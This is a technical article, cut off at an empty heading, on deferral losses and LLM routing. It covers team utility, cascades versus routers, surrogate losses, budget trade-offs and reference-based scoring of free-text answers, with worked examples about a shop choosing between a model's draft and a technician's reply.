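# Team utility and deferral losses for open-ended language model answers

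## How deferral is scored when answers are labels, and why free text is harder

Deferral means passing a query from one answerer to another that is more likely to get it right but costs more to ask. Here the first answerer is a language model, and the second, called the expert, is either a person who knows the field or a stronger model. A deferral rule determines which queries to pass on by weighing numerical scores for how good each party's answer would be against the cost of asking. A data set supplies these scores when the answers are labels, such as "fraud" or "pneumonia", but someone has to construct them when the answers are free text.

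When a customer writes to a shop about a laptop that will not start, a model can draft a reply, and the shop can either send it or hand the customer to a technician. PYMNTS's *Best Buy Uses AI to Stop Passing Customers Around* describes phone handoffs at Best Buy, an American electronics retailer, where each handoff takes more of the customer's time and the retailer has to pay for another conversation. But the shop cannot rule out handoffs altogether. IT-Online's *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (2026) reports that 87% of the 3,566 customers surveyed by the research firm Gartner called a route to a human agent essential.

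The shop can decide whether to defer before or after the model drafts an answer. A router uses only the query to choose who answers. In a cascade, the model always answers first, and a rule then uses the answer, or some signal of the model's confidence in it, to decide whether to defer. The cascade requires a draft for every query but has more information to base the decision on. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) make the same distinction in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* and note that working systems often combine the two approaches.

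In August 2025, ChatGPT began using a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the router on three signals: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. These signals can disagree because people can prefer a wrong reply. For many replies, there is also no measure of correctness.

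### The loss when every answer is a label

The oldest version of the problem, which Chow studied in work from 1957 and 1970, has no expert. A classifier can decline to answer for a fixed penalty c, while a mistake carries a penalty of 1. The classifier should then answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c, regardless of what happens to the declined cases.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the expert into the sum. An input x has one correct label y out of K possible labels. A classifier h proposes a label h(x), the expert would propose a label m, and a second function r, the rejector, outputs 1 to defer and 0 to keep the query. The loss of the whole system is

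L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the model keeps the query, the system pays for the model's error. If it defers, the system pays for the expert's error, and a fee for asking can go into the same term. The expert may also know things that are not in x, as a technician does who has the machine on the bench.

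Most of their analysis uses the simplest costs, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The best possible rule is then to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model's top label to be correct *on that same input*. If deferral also carries a fee c(x), the expert's advantage must be at least as large as the fee. For example, if the model is right with probability 0.80 and the expert with probability 0.95, the gain from deferral is 0.15, which covers a fee of 0.10 but not 0.20. A query that is hard for both should stay with the model, however unsure the model is.

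The loss jumps between 0 and 1, which makes it hard to optimize directly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore train on a smooth substitute that treats "defer" as one more label, number K + 1, and they prove that minimizing it leads to the same best rule as minimizing the original loss. For each training example, the substitute needs only the correct label and whether the expert's label matched it.

One of their experiments shows that the fee for asking can change which system scores better. They simulated an average human annotator from a set of small photographs, each labelled by fifty crowdworkers. The annotator was right 95.22% of the time overall, but 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. Their system kept 51.67% of the images for the classifier and reached 96.29% accuracy. A baseline that compared separately estimated confidences for the classifier and the annotator kept 79.48% and reached 95.09%.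 This comparison included no fee for asking. If the fee for each question had been more than about 4% of the penalty for a mistake, the baseline as trained would have scored better, because it asked much less often.

*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extends the loss to several experts. The penalty for deferring to each expert can combine a weight on that expert's errors with a constant. The paper cites false statements by language models as motivation, but its formal setting is still a fixed list of labels and its experiments are on images.

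### Team utility when a person decides

In Mozannar and Sontag's setting a function decides who answers. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate*, leave the decision to the user. A classifier recommends a label and states its confidence, and the user either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the task alone. A correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β (at least 1), and solving costs λ in time and effort:

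| | Decision correct | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 1 | −β |
| User solves | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let p be the classifier's stated confidence and a the probability that the user, working alone, gets it right. A rational user who takes the confidence at face value accepts when

p − (1 − p)β ≥ a − (1 − a)β − λ

which rearranges to p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β). With a perfect user (a = 1), λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Below 75% confidence the user does better to start over.

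Team utility, the value of the decision minus the cost of the people who worked on it, is Mozannar and Sontag's deferral loss with the sign reversed, up to a constant. Subtracting each entry of the payoff table from 1 gives a loss of 1 + β for a mistake and an added fee of λ for a deferral. After dividing by 1 + β, the acceptance threshold is their rule with a fee of λ/(1 + β).

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the most accurate classifier also gives the highest team utility. It does not have to, because errors on cases the user will solve anyway do no harm. A classifier can therefore raise team utility by getting better on cases where the user relies on it, even if it gets worse on the others. They trained classifiers once for accuracy, as is usual, and once to maximize expected team utility, using two synthetic data sets and four real ones (two on credit, one on reoffending, and MIMIC,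 on deaths in hospital). They averaged the results over 50 splits into training and test data. No people took part, and the threshold rule was used to simulate the user.

They measured utility twice. Empirical utility pays out the table's entries for what actually happened. Expected utility replaces the outcome of an accepted recommendation with the probability that the classifier had given to the true label. For the linear classifiers, at the settings above, the move from ordinary training to utility training did this:

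| Data set | Accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 (synthetic) | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Moons (synthetic) | 0.885 → 0.865 | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| German credit | 0.754 → 0.739 | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| FICO credit | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Recidivism | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
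| MIMIC | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

The paper's text gives Scenario1's final expected utility as 0.606, but its tables consistently list a gain of 0.102, which would make it 0.626. Across all 12 comparisons, including those with small neural networks, expected utility rose in 10, accuracy fell in 11, and empirical utility fell in 9.

A perfect user who solves every case alone earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.500, which is the utility in both the FICO and recidivism rows. Bansal and colleagues confirm that the retrained classifier was always uncertain on FICO, so the user never accepted its answers, and the recidivism figures are consistent with the same explanation. The neural networks also end at 0.500 on these two data sets. So four of the ten gains in expected utility seem to come from removing the model from the team, and in all four the team's actual payoffs fell.

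Suppose a classifier is 80% confident and is right 80% of the time. Accepting its advice yields an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is better than the 0.5 from solving, and its confidence is above the threshold of 0.75. But the expected-utility formula gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 when the classifier is right and 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. Because this is below 0.5, training on the formula pushes the classifier away from advice that the user would benefit from accepting.

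Bansal and colleagues attributed the conflict to a general mismatch between the losses people train on and the metrics they report. They also showed that poor optimization was not the whole explanation. When they searched exhaustively over linear classifiers on two-feature versions of the data, expected utility rose on all six datasets, but empirical utility fell on five. So even when answers are labels, expected and empirical utility can lead to different conclusions about whether to rely on the model at all, although both are computed from the same payoff table.

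The gain in expected utility also depends on the user's accuracy and on β. On FICO, the gain was 0.133 with a user who is right 80% of the time and 0.013 with one who is always right. Raising β from 1 to 5 raises the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.92, and the gain on MIMIC disappears.

### Four assumptions that free text breaks

**One correct answer exists.** Both accounts depend on whether a decision equals y. There is no y for the customer with the dead laptop, because a good reply might be to ask whether the charger's light is on or to book a repair straight away, and two competent technicians could disagree about which is better. Research on language models often avoids this problem by using questions that have one correct answer. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) lists queries with known answers among the most common applications of routing. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and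 colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can send queries to a queue of human experts, which is close to the shop's problem. However, it counts an answer as correct only if it is equivalent to a single ground truth, and its tests use mathematics problems and multiple-choice medical questions.

Their main example of a confidence signal also depends on deciding when two answers are equivalent. The model answers a question several times, and the system counts the answers in the largest group of equivalent ones. Ten drafts of a letter to a customer would all differ, so the count would be useless until someone decides when two drafts amount to the same reply.

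Bansal and colleagues assign the same penalty, β, to every mistake, and Saketos and colleagues also penalize all incorrect answers equally. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss lets ℓ depend on both the predicted label and the correct one. With K labels, a hospital could specify these losses in a K × K table, but nobody can fill in such a table for every possible reply to a customer. A single penalty would treat a reply that gets the shop's opening hours wrong the same as one that tells the customer to puncture a swollen battery. A long reply can also be right in four places and wrong in one.

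Developers do sometimes score free text as if errors were equal. In OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, the company counts responses to financial, medical and legal prompts that contain at least one factual error, and finds them about 68% less common with the new model than with GPT-5.5 Instant. That result is compatible with any mix of trivial and dangerous errors among those that remain. A deferral rule needs to know the mix. (The natural repair is a loss that takes graded quality in place of right and wrong.)

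**When answers are labels, the expert's answer can be checked in the same way as the model's.** Mozannar and Sontag could find out that their annotator was weaker on cats because the photographs had correct labels that didn't depend on the annotator. With free text, the expert's reply is often the only reference, so a grader who compares every answer with it will automatically give the expert full marks. Saketos and colleagues assume that their experts always provide the correct answer, and their system uses expert review to determine whether the model was right.

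The assumption about the expert's accuracy affects who answers. At λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75 if the expert is perfect and 0.55 if the expert is right 80% of the time. A draft with a 65% chance of being acceptable therefore goes to the expert in the first case and to the customer in the second.

The payoff table assumes that the human either accepts the answer or starts afresh. There is little else to do with a label, but the natural way to handle a flawed draft is often to fix the bad sentence and send the rest, which the table doesn't include. Accepting a draft also takes more effort than accepting a label, because someone has to read it first. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they restrict users to accepting or starting afresh, and expect that in practice users will combine a system's advice with their own reasoning.

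*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) relaxes a related restriction, that the system must use the expert's answer unchanged. Its example is a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. The model's raw error may make it look not worth the fee, but subtracting the bias would make its forecasts useful. On four test streams, the paper's method had a lower total cost, fees included, than seven baselines that used the expert's answers as given. But the outcomes are numbers, the loss is squared error, and the correction is a polynomial that the system adds to the forecast. A technician's edit to a letter can't be written as a polynomial, and it takes the technician's time.

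## A deferral loss for answers of graded quality

The loss for labels carries over to free text once a quality score replaces right and wrong. Let q_m(x) be the expected score of the model's answer to query x and q_e(x) that of the expert's answer, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let V be the value in dollars of one full unit of quality, so an answer with a score of 0.7 is worth 0.7V. The model costs c_m to run and the expert costs c_e. Team utility is then V·q_m − c_m if the model answers and V·q_e − c_e if the expert does. Reversing the sign and adding V to both outcomes, which changes no decision, gives the deferral loss:

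L(r) = E[ (V(1 − q_m(x)) + c_m) · 1{r(x) = 0} + (V(1 − q_e(x)) + c_e) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

The system pays for the quality missing from the answer it delivers, and it pays for the work. On a given query, deferring is cheaper exactly when

V(q_e − q_m) > c_e − c_m

So the system should defer when the gain from deferral, converted into dollars, exceeds the extra cost. Suppose the draft for the customer with the dead laptop would score 0.60 and a technician's reply 0.85. The draft costs a cent, the technician's time costs $4, and V is $20. The gain of 0.25 is worth $5, which is more than the extra $3.99, so the system should defer. If V were $10, the gain would be worth $2.50, and the shop should send the draft.

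The threshold that Bansal and colleagues derived for labels is a special case. The quality scores are the classifier's probability of being right, p, and the user's, a, and a right decision is worth V = 1 + β more than a wrong one. With c_e = λ and c_m = 0, the rule becomes (1 + β)(a − p) > λ, or p < a − λ/(1 + β).

### After the model has answered

In a cascade, the system has already paid c_m when it decides whether to defer, so deferring adds the full cost c_e. This makes little difference if a draft costs a cent. The scores change much more, because q_m is now the quality of the actual draft rather than an average over the drafts the model might have written.

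Suppose half the drafts for a certain kind of query score 0.9 and half score 0.3, for an average of 0.6. With the same figures as before, a router defers all of these queries and earns 0.85 × $20 − $4 = $13 on each. A cascade that can distinguish the good drafts from the bad sends the good ones, worth $18 each, and defers the rest for $13 each, which averages $15.50 before the cost of drafting. Seeing the draft is therefore worth $2.50 per query. If a draft cost more than that, the query should go straight to the expert. If the check on the draft were no better than a coin toss, the shop would pay for the draft without learning anything about its quality.

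*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) treats a cascade as a series of routing decisions. At each step the system updates its estimates of quality and cost using the answers so far, then compares stopping with running the next model, the next two, and so on. It has to consider more than the next model because a mediocre second model may be followed by an excellent third one.

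They define the quality of a chain of models as the expected score of its best answer. This makes deferral more attractive than the rule above does, because the system can still send the draft if the stronger model's answer is worse. With free text, someone then has to judge which answer is better.

Their combined method can start with any model and skip others. They report improvements of up to 8% on RouterBench, a public set of model answers for testing routers, and up to 14% on SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks. They also conclude that a cascade gains little without reliable quality estimates for finished answers, even if its models differ greatly in size.

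### Which changes of score change the decisions

The rule depends on the scores only through their difference, q_e − q_m. If a generous grader adds 0.1 to both scores on easy queries, the difference and the decision stay the same. Adding 0.1 to the model's score alone has the same effect as raising the expert's fee by 0.1V, or $2 at V = $20.

Rescaling the grades does no harm if V is adjusted to match. If a grader marks out of 10 instead of 1, the gains are ten times as large, so the shop has to divide V by ten. But no single V can correct for a grader who uses the full scale on billing questions and only the top half on technical ones. With such a grader, the shop would defer too few technical queries relative to billing queries.

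A curved transformation can reverse priorities. Here are two queries before and after squaring every score:

| | Model's score | Expert's score | Gain | Gain after squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Query B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

If the shop could afford only one deferral, it would defer A under the original scores and B under the squared ones. Yet both sets of scores rank all four answers in the same order. So checking that a grader ranks answers as people do isn't enough to show that its scores are fit for deferral. Equal differences in score must also be worth equal amounts of money.

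Coarse scores create a different problem, because changing the cost may not change any decisions. *ALLOT* (2026) describes a router that decides where a language model should store new facts. It scores each option with three yes-or-no probes, so unequal accuracies differ by at least 1/3. The training labels are therefore the same for any price per write between 0 and 1/6, because the price only breaks ties. Similarly, if a shop graded replies on three yes-or-no checks, every extra cost between zero and V/3 would lead to the same deferrals.

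### Training a rule on net gains

On a new query the system can't see both scores, so it has to learn from past queries that both parties answered. For each of these, compute the net gain

g = V(q_e − q_m) − (c_e − c_m)

Deferring is right when g is positive, keeping the query is right when g is negative, and the wrong choice adds |g| to the loss. The total loss of any rule is therefore the loss of a perfect rule plus the sum of |g| over the queries where it makes the wrong choice. This makes training with two answerers a weighted binary classification problem, with the sign of g as the label and |g| as the weight.

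The weights are easy to leave out, since most software for training classifiers counts every example equally by default. An unweighted classifier learns whether deferral saves money on most similar queries, but team utility depends on the average saving. Suppose the router can't tell ten queries apart. Deferring wastes 50 cents on each of nine and prevents a $20 mistake on the tenth. An unweighted classifier defers none of the ten, which is right for nine of them but gives up $20 to save $4.50.

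*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports a severe case of this problem. The same small model was the correct choice for 79.3% of queries, and the router was trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which weights every label equally. The router sent 621 hard queries to the small model and made only one mistake in the other direction. Its decisions depended mainly on query length. A classifier with balanced classes caught some of the hard queries, so the training loss was at least part of the cause. However, balancing classes corrects only for how rare a label is and doesn't account for how serious each mistake is.

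Another approach is to predict each party's utility separately and choose the party with the higher prediction. *RLCascadeRouter* proves that a smaller prediction error can lead to a worse decision. Suppose the model's answer is worth $10 after costs and the expert's is worth $11. Predictions of $11 for the model and $10 for the expert are each off by one dollar and lead to the wrong choice. Predictions of $15 and $16 are each off by five dollars but lead to the right choice, because the error is the same for both parties and cancels when they are compared.

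Training a router on a quantity that is only related to the one used for evaluation can also go wrong. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) studies a router for an African-language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers first trained the router to predict the change in the probability of the correct label but evaluated it on changes in whether the answer was correct. The two quantities had a correlation of only 0.655. The cheap model's confidence was the best available predictor of a change in correctness, though the correlation was very weak (−0.099), and it was unrelated to the change in probability (0.003). The researchers then repeated the experiment with correctness as the training target.

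### Surrogate losses and what their guarantees cover

As with labels, the weighted loss needs a smooth substitute for training, called a surrogate. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, developed one for systems that hand over parts of an answer, and it works equally well for a single decision about a whole answer. Write ℓ_m = V(1 − q_m) + c_m for the loss if the model answers and ℓ_e = V(1 − q_e) + c_e for the loss if the expert does. The rule outputs a number r(x) and defers if it is at least zero. The surrogate is

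ℓ_m · φ(r(x)) + ℓ_e · φ(−r(x)), with, for example, φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

Each party's loss pushes the decision towards the other party. With this φ, the best value of r(x) is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's expected loss to the expert's, which is positive exactly when the model's expected loss is larger. Minimizing the surrogate therefore gives the same decisions as minimizing the original loss.

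With more than two answerers, the general loss is the sum over j of c_j(x, y) · 1{r(x) = j}, where c_j is the full cost of letting answerer j reply. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study this loss for answerers that are already trained. c_j can take almost any form, including V(1 − q_j) plus a fee. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also builds the cost from a prediction loss and a fee, and requires only that the total be bounded.

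Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, apply such a loss to text answers. In extractive question answering, the answer is a stretch of a given passage, so a system only has to find where it starts and ends. The loss penalizes each wrong endpoint separately, so an answer with one wrong endpoint gets half the penalty of an answer with two. This grades quality only crudely, because an endpoint that is off by one word counts the same as one in the wrong paragraph. The optimal rule picks the party with the lowest expected cost, including the fee. If one party has to supply the whole answer, that cost is summed over both endpoints. In the surrogate, the weight on choosing a party is the sum of the costs of all the others. With two parties, this matches the weighting in Rayan and Tewari's surrogate.

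Their main experiments used a small Llama model and two specialist models on three standard question sets. A separate comparison with three earlier routers used only the two specialists. All four methods had an exact-match score of 84.2 when deferral was free. At a fee of 0.25, the new method reached 12.16 in exact match per unit of cost, against about 3.36 for the others. At a fee of 0.5, it reached 3.04 against 1.68. A router that deferred every query and still scored 84.2 would get 0.842/0.25 = 3.37 and 0.842/0.5 = 1.68, so the earlier routers seem not to have responded to the fee at all, which makes them weak baselines. The ratio also favors any method that rarely defers, because the cost in the denominator becomes small. Comparing team utility at each fee would have been a better test.

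A surrogate loss can have three theoretical guarantees of different strengths. Bayes-consistency means that as the expected surrogate loss approaches the lowest value any rule could achieve, the deferral loss does too. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) extends this property to routers and cascades with any number of classifiers. Rayan and Tewari point out that Bayes-consistency holds only in the limit of infinite data. An H-consistency bound is more practical because it applies to the family of rules H that someone can train, such as one kind of neural network. It bounds the excess deferral loss in terms of the excess surrogate loss. Realizable H-consistency covers only cases where some rule in H has zero deferral loss. When every answer has a positive cost, no rule reaches zero, so this guarantee never applies to the loss above. For classifiers, *Realizable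 H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) identifies a surrogate with all three properties for any cost between 0 and 1.

All of these results take the costs as given. If the scores are wrong, training converges on the best rule for the wrong scores. Let e be the error in the measured gain q_e − q_m. The measured and true net gains differ by V·e, so they can have opposite signs only if the true net gain is at most V·|e| in magnitude. A wrong score therefore costs at most V·|e| on each query. At V = $20, a grader that overrates the model by 0.1 relative to the expert can cost up to $2 per query, and more training data won't reduce this. But random errors that average to zero on each kind of query cancel with enough data, because the loss is linear in the scores.

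### A fixed price or a budget

The rule so far assumes that someone knows V, but many organizations instead know how much they can spend. Dekoninck and colleagues maximize expected quality subject to an average cost of at most B per query. They prove that the best router still subtracts a multiple of each answerer's cost from its quality and picks the answerer with the highest result. The multiplier is 1/V, and they find it by trying values on a validation set until spending meets the budget.

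The router breaks ties at random. In one of their examples, two models cost 0.9 and 1 and score 0.8 and 0.9 on generic queries. At a price of 1 they are equally good, and the router sends 70% of these queries to the cheaper model and 30% to the more expensive one. These shares are set so that spending matches the budget.

A budget therefore implies a value of quality, even if no one chose it. Suppose a technician costs $4 per reply, drafting is free, and the gains from deferring four waiting queries are 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. With $8 to spend, the shop defers the first two. It acts as if V were between $13.33 and $20, because at those values a gain of 0.30 is worth $4 and a gain of 0.20 isn't. If three other customers each stood to gain 0.40 on another day with the same budget, the customer with a gain of 0.30 would get the draft. With a fixed V, the shop would make the same decision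 for that customer on both days, but its spending would vary.

A requirement on quality also implies a price. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) minimizes cost subject to a target for user feedback, and adjusts the value of quality after every query:

V(next) = max{0, V(now) + η(target − feedback)}

where η sets the size of the step. Feedback below the target raises V, so the router becomes more willing to pay for a better model, and feedback above it lowers V again. The router never has to know what quality is worth in dollars, but the target has to come from somewhere.

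Researchers who fix the price in advance often use units that are hard to interpret. *Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) gives a correct answer a reward of 1 − α and adds α times a cost reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At α = 0.2, a correct answer is worth four times the whole range of costs. The paper's main experiments set α to 0, which leaves cost out. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) takes logarithms of costs and scales them by the largest cost in the data set, so an increase from $1 to $2 counts for more than an increase from $10 to $11.

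*ALLOT* trains its router on labels that include a fixed price and, after training, separately applies a cutoff to the router's output to keep the system within its budget.

### Subtracting the cost or multiplying by it

Pulishetty, Ghantasala and colleagues (2025), in *One Head, Many Models*, compare the usual linear trade-off, q − c/V, with an exponential one, q · exp(−c/V), where q is quality, c is cost and V is the user's willingness to pay. They tested both on RouterBench with oracle routers, which know every model's actual score and cost. In the table below, average quality is the area under the curve of quality against cost, divided by the range of costs. Sensitivity measures how much quality changes when V changes.

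| Set of models | Average quality, linear | Average quality, exponential | Sensitivity, linear | Sensitivity, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 0.856 | 0.842 | 0.0155 | 0.0035 |
| Pool 2 | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.0213 | 0.0027 |
| Pool 3 | 0.875 | 0.874 | 0.0260 | 0.0040 |
| Pool 4 | 0.804 | 0.836 | 0.0258 | 0.0019 |

Pulishetty and colleagues recommend the exponential form because its results depend less on V. Its higher average quality in pool 4 is probably an artefact of the values of V they tried or the range of costs they averaged over. Dekoninck and colleagues proved that, with true scores, the linear rule gives the highest possible quality at every budget, so the exponential rule cannot beat it at the same budget.

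The exponential rule also measures a gain by the ratio of the scores instead of their difference. Taking logarithms shows that it defers when log(q_e/q_m) > (c_e − c_m)/V. An improvement from 0.10 to 0.25 multiplies quality by 2.5, while one from 0.60 to 0.90 multiplies it by only 1.5. If the budget covers only one deferral, the exponential rule defers the first query and the linear rule defers the second, where the score rises by twice as much. If the model's score is zero, the exponential rule defers for any improvement, whatever the expert costs.

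Multiplying both scores by a constant doesn't change the decision under this rule, but adding a constant to both now can. At the same V, the exponential rule defers every query that the linear rule would defer to a more expensive expert, and usually others. It may help someone who has to guess V, because it is not very sensitive to V. A business that knows what a good reply is worth has no reason to use it, because its costs are subtracted from its income.

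### Quality is an average over sampled answers

A language model can give different answers to the same query, so q_m(x) is an expectation over the answers it might give. Most router training sets, however, contain one answer per model and query. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, measured how much this matters on three data sets, GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and DROP-800 (questions about a passage that require counting or arithmetic). They took 200 queries from each and had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every query. Six models then answered each paraphrase five times at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes the wording vary between runs, which gave 25 scored answers per model and query.

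They then checked whether the best model for a query changed when they drew different single answers from the 25. It did for 97.0% of queries on GPQA, 66.5% on DROP-800 and 64.5% on MATH-500. Changing the temperature did not eliminate the problem.

On DROP-800, the winner from a single draw differed from the winner based on all the answers 47.1% of the time. This measures a single draw's reliability more directly than the flip rates, which do not mean that one draw picks the wrong model 97% of the time. With six models and mostly right-or-wrong scores, many draws also end in ties, and a flip between two models that are about equally good makes almost no difference.

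The effect on trained routers was smaller. Lai and colleagues built 100 training sets with one random answer per model and query, trained a router on each, and compared the routers' average utility with that of a router trained on all 25 answers. They did this for seven kinds of router, and training on all 25 answers gave higher utility in 40 of 42 comparisons. The average improvement was about 0.018 on a scale where most utilities lay between 0.4 and 0.8. Training on three versions of each query, with three answers to each version, worked almost as well as training on all 25 answers.

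Part of that improvement came from a penalty on erratic models. Their utility also subtracts 0.2 times the standard deviation of a model's scores. For one kind of router, average utility was 0.612 with single answers, 0.626 with repeated answers and 0.648 with the penalty added. When every answer is either right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers. On GPQA and MATH-500, the penalty is therefore a nonlinear function of the average score, and it can change priorities as squaring does.

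Training on one sampled answer per query harms some methods more than others. One sampled score is noisy but right on average, so a classifier that uses net gains as weights will still converge on the right rule if it is trained on enough queries. A classifier that learns only which model scored higher on each draw may not converge on that rule. For example, if one model always scores 0.6 and another scores 0.7 three times out of five and 0 otherwise, the second model wins most draws but averages only 0.42. Lai and colleagues did not test whether it would have been better to use the same number of model calls to get one answer each for 25 times as many queries.

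The noise is worst when scores are pass or fail and success is rare. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) examines software agents that complete 2% to 36% of their tasks on web pages. A router can learn from a task only if one option succeeds and another fails, and those are the tasks whose results flip when the researchers repeat an identical run. Their first recommendation is to give each task a graded score, because then even failed runs would provide information.

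Repeated sampling is cheap when the expert is another model. A technician who costs $4 a reply will rarely answer the same customer's question 25 times, so the human term in the gain from deferral is usually estimated from one answer.

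## Reference answers, rubrics and partial credit

The deferral rule needs one score for the model's answer and another for the expert's. One way to get these scores is to have someone write a good answer in advance, called the reference, and measure how closely each answer matches it.

### Matching the words of a reference

Suppose the reference reply to the customer with the dead laptop is "Hold the power button for thirty seconds." The model might draft "Press and hold the power key for half a minute," which is the same advice, or "Hold the power button for three seconds," which is wrong. Four common scores rate the two drafts like this:

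| Score | Right advice, different words | Wrong advice, similar words |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.47 | 0.86 |

Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. It works for short facts, but even then it gives "30 seconds" a 0 if the reference is "thirty seconds".

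Token F1 scores an answer by the words it shares with the reference. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The right draft has ten words and shares four of them with the seven-word reference, so its F1 is 8/17. A good answer scores lower when it uses synonyms for the reference's words or includes useful sentences that the reference lacks.

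ROUGE, originally a score for summaries, compares sequences of words. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighboring words that the answer and the reference share. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, so an answer that makes the same points in a different order also scores lower.

These errors can reverse a deferral decision. Suppose the technician would write the reference word for word, again for $4, and a full unit of quality is still worth $20. By token F1, deferring the correct draft gains 0.53, or about $10.60, and deferring the wrong one gains 0.14, or about $2.90. Only the first gain exceeds the $4 fee, so the shop would pay the technician to repeat the model's good advice and would send the customer the bad advice.

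BERTScore compares meanings. A language model called BERT turns each word of both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The score matches each word with the most similar word in the other text, averages the similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages as F1 does. This lets "key" match "button", but it also treats "thirty" as similar to "three". A good reply that offers to book a repair still scores low, because little in it corresponds to the reference.

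BARTScore uses BART, a model that generates one text from another. *Doing More with Less* (2025), a survey of routing methods, describes the score as the probability of generating the answer from the reference. Software usually reports the average logarithm of each word's probability, so scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. A good answer scores lower if it includes anything to which BART assigns a low probability given the reference, such as a part number or a correct detail that the reference omits.

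### Turning BARTScore gaps into labels

Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid LLM*, built one of the first routers between language models and trained it on BARTScore. They wanted something cheaper than asking GPT-4 to rank answers, and they considered ROUGE a poor match for human judgment. Their router reads a query and sends it to a small model S or a large model L. Its training labels depend on the quality gap

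H(x) = q(S(x)) − q(L(x))

which is the gain from deferral with the sign reversed. They tried three kinds of label. The hard label comes from one answer per model and is 1 if H is at least zero. The soft label estimates the probability that H is at least zero, using ten answers from each model.

Soft labels fail when the large model is much better than the small one. With FLAN-T5 (800 million parameters) as the small model and Llama-2 (13 billion) as the large one, the label was zero for almost 90% of queries, which left the router little to learn from. The third kind of label therefore estimates the probability that H is at least −t, so an answer from the small model counts as good enough if it falls short of the large model's by no more than a margin t.

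The router trained on 10,000 queries from a collection of real instructions. The table shows how far BARTScore fell, compared with always using the large model, when the router sent 40% of queries to the small one:

| Small and large model | Hard labels | Soft labels | Soft labels with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B and 13B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2 13B and GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.5% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
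| FLAN-T5 800M and Llama-2 13B | 13.8% | 13.1% | 10.3% |

The margin t helped most where the models differed most. It also has an economic interpretation that the paper doesn't use. Under the deferral rule, the small model should keep a query if its answer falls short of the large model's by no more than (c_L − c_S)/V, the large model's extra cost divided by the value of quality, and t plays the role of this threshold. Ding and colleagues instead choose t to make the training labels differ from each other as much as possible. If every label were 0 or 1, this would mean choosing the margin at which half the queries count as easy, whatever the large model costs. An operator can still choose how many queries go to each model by moving the cutoff on the router's output, but the order in which queries qualify depends on t.

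Soft labels also don't reflect the size of a win, so they can favor a small model that wins often but is worse on average. Averaging the gaps themselves would avoid this.

Ding and colleagues checked their routers against GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 10. The gap between two models' BARTScores and the gap between their GPT-4 ratings had a correlation of 0.46 for one pair of models, 0.38 for another and 0.26 for a third. The routers did worse by GPT-4's ratings when the correlation was lower. They suggest measuring this correlation on a small sample before training on BARTScore. This is sensible, but even a correlation of 0.46, which they call high, means that one gap explains only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

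### Percentages of a score with an arbitrary zero

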